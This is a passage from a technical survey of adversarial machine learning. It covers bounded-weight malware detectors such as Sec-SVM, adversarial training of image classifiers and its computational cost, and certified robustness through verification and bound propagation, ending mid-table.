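At a 1% false-positive rate, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell to 60% after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, but the ratio is 7.5. They also call Sec-SVM's performance against well-informed attackers "unsatisfying" and recommend retraining it often so that an attacker's knowledge of the detector goes out of date.

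The value of the extra thirteen changes depends on how hard they are to make. Demontis and colleagues argue that an attacker who has to alter many features will probably break the malware or leave visible traces. Adding an unused permission is easy, but hiding a system call means encrypting the code that makes it, and one mistake can stop the app from running. Demontis and colleagues used this difference when they tuned Sec-SVM, allowing larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a benign app. The attacker then gains more from removing features, which is difficult, than from adding them.

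### Averaging as an alternative

Demontis and colleagues compared Sec-SVM with another method that evens out the weights, averaging 50 linear classifiers. Each classifier uses only half of the features, so those without the dominant feature must use others in its place. The average therefore gives the dominant feature less weight and its substitutes more.

Without an attack, the average had the best detection rate, above 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Its largest weight was about 1, between the ordinary detector's 2.5 and Sec-SVM's 0.5, and its security also fell between theirs. A designer who cares most about detection when there is no attack could reasonably prefer it.

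The averaging method may take no more computation to train than Sec-SVM, even though training its 50 classifiers takes about 20 times the work of training one. Sec-SVM needs only one classifier, but the researchers chose its bounds from nine combinations and tested each by five-fold cross-validation. That took 45 training runs on four-fifths of the data, or about 36 times the work of one full run. The averaging method also has settings to choose, such as the share of features each classifier uses, but it can work without a search over bounds.

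Both methods protect only against an attacker who changes a few features by a large amount. If an attacker could shift all ten features in the toy example by 0.1, the even and uneven detectors would both lose 1 point, because their weights have the same total. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) tested this kind of attack on about 100,000 apps. The F-measure of the linear detectors fell by 68–84%, and combining two linear models helped only marginally. The result has little bearing on Drebin, because yes-or-no features cannot shift by a tenth, but it suggests that an ensemble cannot be relied on under every threat model.

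### What the bounds still cost

In the original experiment, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less unmodified malware than the ordinary detector. The tuning made this likely, because Demontis and colleagues chose the bounds that gave the highest sum of the detection rate without attack and one hundredth of the average detection rate under attack. Bounds that lost one percentage point on unmodified malware therefore had to gain a hundred points under attack to compensate.

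Other researchers, who set the bounds differently, found a much larger loss. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, with 5,952 malicious apps in the test set. The ordinary detector caught 5,330 of these (90%), and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The researchers had limited every Sec-SVM weight to 0.25, after allowing a loss of up to 2% in a measure that averages performance over all possible thresholds. A detector can lose little on that measure and still lose a lot at the threshold actually in use. Part of the gap may also come from different false-positive rates, which the comparison did not hold equal. Even so, a company that blocks malware every day would want to know whether it was giving up one point of detection or twenty.

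The model also becomes dense. An ordinary detector can be sparse, with most weights at or near zero, which makes it compact and easy to inspect. But an attacker can defeat a detector that relies on a few features by changing those few, so a secure detector needs many features, including redundant ones. Storage is a minor concern, since 10,000 four-byte weights take up 40 kilobytes. Explaining the detector's warnings may be a bigger problem. Drebin explains a warning by listing the features that contributed most to it, and such a list is less useful when hundreds of features contributed about equally.

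Tuning requires simulated attacks, because accuracy on ordinary data cannot show which bounds give more security. These attacks take little computation for a linear detector, since the program sorts the weights and changes features in that order. Somebody still has to decide which features an attacker could add or remove without breaking the app. Demontis and colleagues considered giving larger weights to features that are harder to manipulate, but thought these might be very difficult to identify. They concluded that equal bounds might be the better choice in practice.

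### When malware has the features of a benign app

A detector classifies an app using only a list of the app's features. If a malicious app and a benign app have the same list, every classifier gives both the same label, however it was trained, so it either misses the malware or blocks the benign app.

Demontis and colleagues came close to this situation with an attacker who did not know the detector and made malware resemble benign apps. After many changes, the malware's features had almost the same distribution as those of benign apps. They concluded that no learning algorithm could separate the two groups satisfactorily and that the weakness lay in the choice of features. Malware that downloads or decrypts its harmful code only when it runs causes a similar problem because static analysis cannot examine that code.

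Better features could raise this limit, but they have drawbacks. A version of Sec-SVM trained only on manifest features, which attackers cannot remove, detected significantly less malware even without an attack. Running each app and recording its behaviour reveals more than reading its code, but it takes much more time and computation.

Another option is a monotonic classifier, in which adding a feature can never make an app look more benign. A linear detector would have this property if none of its weights were negative. *Intriguing Properties* notes that someone has to select suitable features by hand, and that in earlier work on Windows malware the method produced many false positives and reduced detection by 13% on average.

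More elaborate training does not remove the dependence on features either. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, can work better with compact, dense feature sets. Drebin instead uses a very large number of features, and any one app has only a few of them. Bostani and colleagues also warn that a linear classifier may forget earlier corrections as it learns from new attacks, because it is so inflexible.

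### Attacks on working apps

*Intriguing Properties* also challenged how Demontis and colleagues measured security. Its attack modified actual apps instead of lists of features, by inserting code from benign apps into malware. One insertion can add many features at once, so changing fifty features is not necessarily much more work for an attacker than changing five. Every app modified without a software error evaded the detector under test, whether the ordinary one or Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but most modifications still took less than 100 seconds per app. The paper concluded that counting changed features had overestimated the protection.

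The earlier attack was probably less reliable than its 100% success rate suggests. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that inserting whole sections of benign code often produced apps that failed to build or no longer behaved as intended. Earlier researchers had missed this because they checked little more than whether a modified app would install and start. The finding partly supports the original argument that many changes are risky for the attacker, though several of the *DroidBreaker* researchers, including Biggio and Roli, had also worked on Sec-SVM. However, Scano and colleagues then built a more careful attack, compared the apps' behaviour before and after modification, and still achieved high evasion rates against four detectors, so working malware can still evade detection.

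### The 2025 competition

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) argues that the field lacks comprehensive ways to evaluate its defences. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues organised a competition the same year that provided a common test and included Sec-SVM as a baseline. The winning team was independent of Sec-SVM's inventors, but the baseline was not, because two of them, Demontis and Biggio, were among the organisers.

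Competitors trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019. The organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020–2022 and allowed at most 1% false positives. The attacker knew the features and could query the detector without limit. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) report the detection rates below, by number of features the attacker changed, in *DeepTrust*, the paper on the winning system. For comparison, they also ran XGBoost, which was not a competition entry, on the same test.

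| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

Sec-SVM scores only two points lower than Drebin without an attack, and after 25 changes it still catches 187 of the 1,250 malicious apps (15%), while Drebin catches 6. That is a good result for one extra constraint in training, but 15% is far too low for a detector to be the only defence. The rates are lower than in the 2017 experiment partly because the attacks were larger. The test apps were also newer than the training apps, and the full set of 1,461,078 features gave the attacker many more to choose from.

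DeepTrust does much better by passing each app through two neural networks in turn, both adversarially trained but in different ways. It also took more engineering. The team searched for a network design, then for training settings, and finally set several thresholds by hand. They also tuned the networks against attacks of 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same sizes as in the competition, so the winning figures might be lower against a different attack.

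In another part of the competition, an attacker who knew neither the detector nor its features modified real apps. Sec-SVM detected 11.7% of them and Drebin 3.8%. A neural network designed for regular updating, with no specific protection against evasion, detected 35.8%, although it caught only 59% of unmodified malware. In both tests, bounding the weights was clearly better than leaving them unbounded, but it was no longer the best defence available.

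A developer who relies on ordinary benchmarks has little reason to look for any of this. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional models with recent neural networks on unmodified apps. In one comparison, boosted decision trees had an F-measure of 0.98, against 0.97 for a specialised network, and needed significantly less computing time. A team choosing a model from such results could easily pick boosted trees, but when Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran that kind of model on the competition's test, it caught almost nothing after 25 changes.

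### Use by antivirus companies

Demontis and colleagues report using their algorithm in research on malicious PDF and JavaScript files, but they name no company that adopted it. The later tests do not identify a commercial product with bounded weights either. Scano and colleagues tested commercial scanners through VirusTotal, and their modified apps cut the number of detections by roughly half. So the scanners are vulnerable to this kind of evasion, but their verdicts do not show which learning methods, if any, the companies use to resist it.

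If antivirus companies considered Sec-SVM and rejected it, training time is unlikely to have been the reason. They could have objected to detecting less malware every day in exchange for protection that a determined attacker can still evade. A company that already runs suspicious apps to observe their behaviour would also gain less from strengthening a detector that only reads their code.

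## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Bounding the weights protected Drebin with little extra computation because its score is linear. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels, so no simple limit on the weights gives the same protection, and designers usually turn to adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set out the form of this method that later work builds on.

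### An attack inside every training step

Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is stored as colour values between 0 and 255. The usual perturbation budget, written 8/255, lets the attacker change every value by at most 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. People rarely notice such a change.

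For each batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds a small random change $\delta$, within the budget, to each image.
2. It runs the changed images through the network and computes the loss (the forward pass). Then it works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each colour value (the backward pass).
3. It moves each colour value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
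4. It moves any value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection that gives projected gradient descent its name.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken $K$ attack steps.
6. It updates the network's weights as in ordinary training, but on the attacked images with their correct labels.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big).$$

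With a step of 2/255, the attack can move a colour value from its original level to the edge of the budget in four steps. Further steps let it move the value back if the gradient changes direction.

The attack could miss the worst image, because a network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of five images from 100,000 random starting points. The attacks ended at different peaks, but the losses there were all very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 46%, at a time when most other defences were failing against strong attacks.

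Adversarial training therefore avoids most of the theoretical requirements of the prediction games. The designer only has to choose the budget, and does not have to estimate the attacker's costs, prove that an equilibrium is unique, or use a convex loss.

### What the attack steps cost

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass for each batch. Adversarial training makes $K$ such pairs to build the attacked images and one more to update the weights, or $K+1$ in total. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use this rule, and it gives the following times for a model that takes 10 GPU-hours to train normally. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor.)

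| Attack steps $K$ | Pairs of passes per batch | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 10 GPU-hours |
| 1 | 2 | 20 GPU-hours |
| 7 | 8 | 80 GPU-hours |
| 10 | 11 | 110 GPU-hours |
| 30 | 31 | 310 GPU-hours |

More processors can work on different images at the same time, but the attack steps for each image must run in order, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

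The rule slightly overstates the computation needed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the arithmetic operations. A backward pass takes about as much work as two forward passes when it finds gradients for the weights, but only about as much as a single forward pass when it finds gradients only for the image. Including the forward pass that precedes it, an attack step therefore takes as much work as two forward passes, and an ordinary training step as much as three. Ten attack steps and an update come to 23, which is 7.7 times ordinary training instead of 11. In their own training the factor was 9, because their loss also compares the network's outputs on the original and attacked images. At that factor, the 10-hour run would take about 90 hours. Measured times are in the same range. With seven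 attack steps, Shafahi and colleagues report 5,418 minutes against 780 for ordinary training, or 6.9 times as long.

After training, a robust network takes no more computation per prediction than an ordinary network of the same size. But Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. If a designer chooses a larger network for this reason, every prediction takes more computation.

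The computing power needed for adversarial training was an obstacle on large image collections. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one team used 128 GPUs to train on it with 30 attack steps, and another used 53 GPUs with ten steps.

### Using each gradient twice

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradients for the weights in ordinary training can also compute the gradients for the image, which an attack needs, with almost no extra computation. Their "free" method uses both sets of gradients at once, updating the weights and moving the image one attack step further.

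One such update gives only one attack step, which is too weak, so the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and the attack on those images builds up over $m$ steps. To keep the total work constant, it goes through the training set only $1/m$ as many times. The weights change between attack steps, so each gradient comes from a slightly different network.

On CIFAR-10, training with eight repeats took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The network had a clean accuracy of 85.96% and a robust accuracy of 46.33%, compared with 87.25% and 45.53% for seven-step adversarial training. More repeats made the network more robust up to a point but lowered its clean accuracy.

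On ImageNet, free training made it possible to train a robust classifier in about two days on a single machine with four GPUs, but the result was less robust than with two-step training. At a budget of 4/255, free training took 3,016 minutes and reached a robust accuracy of 31.8%, while two-step training took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.3%. Shafahi and colleagues point out that free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, nearly closes the gap, at 36.0%. However, that network takes about 2.4 times as long to train, so free training is then only about 1.4 times as fast as two-step training of the smaller network, instead of 3.5 times. The larger network also needs more computation for every prediction.

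### One step from a random start

The attack that needs the least computation takes a single step as large as the whole perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, but researchers stopped training with it because the resulting networks failed against multi-step attacks. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived it by starting from a random point within the budget and lengthening the step slightly, to 10/255 for a budget of 8/255.

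They also borrowed two techniques from a competition for fast ordinary training. One raises and then lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, over a short run. The other does much of the arithmetic at half precision. They applied both techniques to all three methods and measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Passes through the data | Seconds per pass | Total time |
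|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step training | 10 | 105 | 17.5 minutes |
| Free training, eight repeats | 80 | 13 | 17.4 minutes |
| Single-step training | 15 | 25 | 6.3 minutes |

Each pass of seven-step training takes 4.1 times as long as a pass of single-step training, almost exactly the ratio of 8 to 2 that the $K+1$ rule predicts. Single-step training needs more passes, though, so seven-step training takes only 2.8 times as long in total.

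The paper compares these six minutes with the 4,966 minutes that the original seven-step code took on the same hardware. The reduction is almost 800-fold, but only a factor of 2.8 comes from using an attack that needs less computation. The rest comes from the learning-rate schedule, faster arithmetic, a smaller network and stopping at 45%. These speed-ups also shorten ordinary training, so they hardly change how many times longer robust training takes. For someone deciding whether to use the method, the total time may matter more than this ratio, and with the speed-ups even seven-step training took less than 20 minutes.

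In experiments by Wong and colleagues, seven-step training reached 50.7% accuracy under attack after 69 minutes, while the best single-step network reached 46.1% after 12 minutes. They describe single-step training as just as effective as the multi-step method, which is true at 45% accuracy but not when training continues.

On ImageNet, single-step adversarial training took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 52 hours for free adversarial training. Both methods reached about 43% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but single-step training had lower clean accuracy, at 60.9% compared with 64.4% for free training.

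### Sudden collapse

Partway through single-step training, a classifier's accuracy against a multi-step attack can suddenly drop to zero. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting, and their CIFAR-10 results show that small changes in the settings determine whether it happens.

| Start and step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No random start, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
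| Random start, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The network with the highest clean accuracy has no robustness. An engineer who chose settings by clean accuracy would pick it, and testing it with the single-step attack used in training would not reveal the problem. The learning rate and the length of training also affect the risk of this failure. Wong and colleagues recommend running a multi-step attack on a few training images throughout training and stopping when robust accuracy collapses. This only partly fixed the problem for the last network in the table, which ended with 40.4% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy.

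The collapse is possible because a single step finds the worst change only if the loss rises in a straight line across the allowed range of changes, as a linear classifier's score does. Training can curve a network's loss so that it is low where the single step lands but still high at points nearer the original image. The network then appears robust during training even though smaller changes can fool it.

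Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to changes of every size within the budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this variety is not crucial. A random start also makes the average change smaller, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over short distances. This explanation fits a later finding in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) that a step of only 4/255 avoided the collapse. A random start also helps less as the budget grows, as the explanation implies. At 16/255, single-step training with a random start reached 22.2% robust accuracy, against 30.7% for ten-step training.

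Much of the recent work on reducing the computation needed for training tries to prevent this collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. The thesis adds a penalty that discourages this and reports that the penalty prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation. *SORA* (2026) proposes attacks that also use second-order information, meaning how the gradient changes, without extra computation. It still includes plain single-step training in its comparisons to test which methods overcome the collapse.

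A team that wants the form of adversarial training that needs the least compute now faces a difficult choice among many remedies for catastrophic overfitting. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) sets out a common framework for comparing them fairly. Specialists have studied the problem since 2020 and still explain it in different ways. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a gradual movement of the weights.

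### Other ways for training to go wrong

Multi-step training has a slower version of this problem, called robust overfitting. Partway through training, robust accuracy on new images peaks and then declines, even as the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, so training for longer produces a worse model. Engineers usually guard against this by attacking a set of held-back images at intervals and keeping the version of the network that performs best. These extra attacks add to the already heavy computation. The last version can be a poor guide to what a method can do, so researchers have to state which version they tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, reports that its training method beats the standard ones when the last versions are compared.

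Standard network components can also interfere with adversarial training. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch of images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which describes a method that uses attacked images to improve ordinary recognition, reports unreasonably high training accuracy when the network was attacked and trained on the same batch. The averages leaked information about the other images, which the network exploited. Shuffling the images into different subsets fixed this. Reusing gradients, as free training does, also made training unstable at first, probably because the attack and the weight update used different averages.

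Some fast methods save computation by storing the change they found for each image and starting from it the next time they train on that image. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* notes that this takes more memory. At one byte per colour value, the stored changes would take about 150 megabytes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and about 180 gigabytes for 1.2 million ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels.

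Techniques that work separately may also fail together. Wong and colleagues report that free training on ImageNet performed worse when they combined it directly with the other speed-ups from their paper. The basic algorithm takes only a few lines of code and the speed-ups only a few more, so most of the labour goes into finding settings that work and noticing when they have stopped working.

### Defences that passed weak tests

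*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking in which every model faces the same attack, so that weak attacks don't make defences look strong. This attack, AutoAttack, combines four methods and needs no manual tuning. The ranking also accepts results from attacks that outside researchers design against a particular model.

An early version of the RobustBench table, from about the end of 2020, shows why a common test was necessary. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Four published defences, two of them from leading conferences, had robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, so someone who picked a defence from the literature in those years could have paid for training that gave almost no robustness. The original network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the single-step network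 of Wong and colleagues had 43.21%.

Proper testing takes a lot of computation. Wong and colleagues tested their networks with 50 attack steps from each of ten random starts, which is up to 500 pairs of passes per image. That comes to as many as 5 million pairs for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, more than three times the roughly 1.5 million used to train their fastest network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked only a quarter of the test images to save computation, which made its accuracies about half a percentage point too high. Tests that take less computation may be possible. A 30-step attack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack with far fewer steps.

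*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard test is unrealistically strong. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, simple detectors recognised the altered images almost every time, so an operator could reject them without a robust classifier. The objection is reasonable if the attacker does not know about the detector, but one who does can try to fool the detector and the classifier together. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in 2017.

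RobustBench also reduces implementation work by offering trained robust models that a developer can load with one line of code. This helps researchers most, because a company that wants to recognise damaged parts or forbidden images has its own classes and would still have to do some robust training itself.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Results from Shafahi and colleagues allow a comparison across three image collections. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes.

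| Collection and budget | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | Robust network, clean accuracy | Robust network, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, seven-step | 95.0% | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255, seven-step | 78.8% | 59.9% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet, 2/255, free | 76.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to just over 87% on CIFAR-10 and by 19 percentage points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, accuracy falls by 12 points even though the perturbation budget is only a quarter as large.

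The TRADES loss, which many of the leading methods use, lets designers adjust the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. It adds the loss on the original image to a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and attacked versions. A larger weight makes the network more robust but usually lowers its clean accuracy somewhat.

The best robust models have recovered much of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that in June 2026 the 2024 model of Bartoldson and colleagues still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The leading method on CIFAR-100 dated from 2023. The top CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy is only about one point below that of the ordinary network in the 2020 table, but the best ordinary classifiers have since come close to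 100%.

It is hard to tell how much of that remaining gap comes from adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of this loss of accuracy across 98 CIFAR-10 models, warns that comparing robust models with the top models in a general ranking mixes in differences between network designs, so it also collected the ordinary accuracy of the same designs. But a company would make the cruder comparison, because it would choose between the best ordinary model and the best robust model it could get.

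### Buying robustness with scale

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved merely because nobody has spent enough computation on it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they produced the rest with image generators of varying quality. For data of a given quality, the loss followed the formula

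$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images lower $E$ as well as the loss at every practical size.

The formula showed that earlier researchers had used computation inefficiently by training networks that were too large on too few images. With good synthetic data, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate as computation increases. For a hundredfold increase in computation, the network should be about nine times larger and the number of images about eleven times larger. The team used the formula to train a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record holder had 267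 million weights and reached 70.69% with the same training computation. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the computation to run. A designer can shrink the network further, since halving it from its most efficient size raises training computation by only about 10%.

The record model needed 500 million training examples, drawn from about 300 million different synthetic images, and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Reaching human performance in the same way would take about $10^{30}$ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024 would take 3,000 years to perform them. They conclude that further progress has to come from better algorithms and network designs.

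Training the record model looks affordable by the same estimate, since $10^{21}$ operations would take one GPU about four weeks at that idealised speed. Photographs of 224 by 224 pixels have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, so a comparable run on them might take around four years on one GPU, or two weeks on a hundred. A large technology company could easily afford this, but a small one might not. Either company would also need an image generator that could supply hundreds of millions of realistic training examples for its task.

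The scaling formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, however much computation the designer uses. To find out why, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify these images. The team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object in the label. Some showed a different object so plainly that most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%.

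The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but each has weaknesses. The formula extrapolates to hundreds of millions of times more computation than the record model used. The human figure comes from three people who all worked on the study, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. The finding about invalid images is firmer. A budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a small picture shows, so part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. When the team left out the invalid images, their model's robust accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%.

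*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 36 image models against random perturbations, common corruptions, changes of artistic style, geometric masks and pasted objects. On average, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of these attacks by 13.4 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by 3.2. None of the attacks used the model's gradients to look for its weakest point. Attacks that do so can reduce the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 95% to zero. The study therefore measures how well models cope with unusual images, and it cannot replace a test of worst-case robustness.

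### Use in products

Shafahi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that few could afford the computation adversarial training requires. They cited the number of GPUs that research teams had needed for ImageNet. Wong and colleagues also complained that slow training held back research. Neither paper reports a company rejecting the method because of its cost, and none of the studies discussed here names a product that uses an adversarially trained image classifier. Zimmerli and colleagues list content moderation and self-driving cars among the systems that adversarial attacks threaten, but do not describe how the operators of those systems respond.

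In 2020, four consumer graphics cards could train a robust ImageNet network in 12 hours, which should have made training time much less of an obstacle. But that network misclassified about 39% of ordinary photographs, compared with 24% for the ordinary network that Shafahi and colleagues had trained. An operator could reject that loss of accuracy even if the training were free. The protection also covers only small changes spread over the pixels. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter can crop it, cover part of it or draw on it, without keeping the changes within 8/255 per pixel.

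## Image classifiers with guaranteed robustness

The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 withstands AutoAttack on 73.71% of the test images, but a stronger attack might still fool it on some of those images. A certificate rules this out by showing that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrast certificates with ordinary defences, which respond to particular attacks and fail when an attacker finds one the designer did not expect.

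A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would be certified on every image, so certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct.

Designers can obtain certificates by verification, which analyses the network's arithmetic to prove that the label cannot change. They can also use randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image, takes the majority label, and derives a statistical guarantee from the votes.

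### Why exact verification is hard

Verification research deals mostly with networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the neuron is on) and zero otherwise (the neuron is off). Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any allowed change alters the label. But $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

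Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\,b-a-c)$ outputs 1 if the statement "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" is false and 0 if it is true. If the network has one such neuron for each statement in the puzzle, a solution is an input that makes all of them output 0.

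An input could contain values such as 0.5, which are not valid solutions to the puzzle. Two more neurons for each variable rule these out by computing $\max(0,a)-\max(0,2a-1)$, which, for values from 0 to 1, is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that always worked quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

This result describes the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition uses 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, to test verifiers for bugs. In 2026, four of the thirteen programs solved all 100 within a limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

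### Bounds worked out by hand

Faster methods calculate bounds on what the network can output. Consider a tiny network that takes two colour values, $x_1=50$ and $x_2=40$, and computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2-58.$$

A positive score $s$ means "cat". This image scores $90-10-58=22$. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 10. Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

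1. The inputs lie between 40 and 60 for $x_1$ and between 30 and 50 for $x_2$.
2. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 70 and 110. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between $40-50=-10$ and $60-30=30$.
3. The ReLU leaves the range of the sum unchanged and cuts the range of the difference to between 0 and 30.
4. The score is therefore at least $70-30-58=-18$.

The bound is negative, so it does not prove that the label is safe. But no attacker can reach −18, because $x_1$ would have to be 40 in one neuron and 60 in the other. Intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same input. However, computing them takes only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary prediction.

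Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. On the range from −10 to 30, the output of the second neuron never rises above the straight line $0.75(x_1-x_2)+7.5$. Putting this line in place of $h_2$ gives

$$s\;\ge\;0.25x_1+1.75x_2-65.5\;\ge\;10+52.5-65.5=-3.$$

The bound is much closer to the truth but still negative. Branch-and-bound removes the remaining error by treating the undecided neuron's two states separately. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the neuron outputs exactly $x_1-x_2$ and the score is $2x_2-58$, whose lowest value is 2. If $x_1<x_2$, the neuron outputs zero and the score is $x_1+x_2-58$, which is at least 12. The score is positive in both cases, so the image has a certificate.

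Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so thirty can give over a billion. A verifier keeps the number down by dropping a case as soon as its bounds prove it safe, and by choosing carefully which neuron to split next. Given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample, but for large networks this may take far too long.

### Training with bounds

In an ordinary deep network, the intervals widen from layer to layer until they are useless. Designers therefore train the network to keep them narrow. For each training image, they calculate the lowest score the intervals allow for the correct class and the highest scores they allow for the others, and minimise the loss on these scores. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, this loss is never lower than the worst-case loss within the budget.

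Training with plain intervals needs no attack steps, so each training step takes less computation than in ten-step adversarial training. The larger drawback is lower accuracy. Penalizing every loose bound also penalizes useful features, so current methods relax the penalty. One of them, MTL-IBP, combines the interval loss with the loss on attacked images. Ladner and colleagues report these results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP and then checked by a leading verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

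| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
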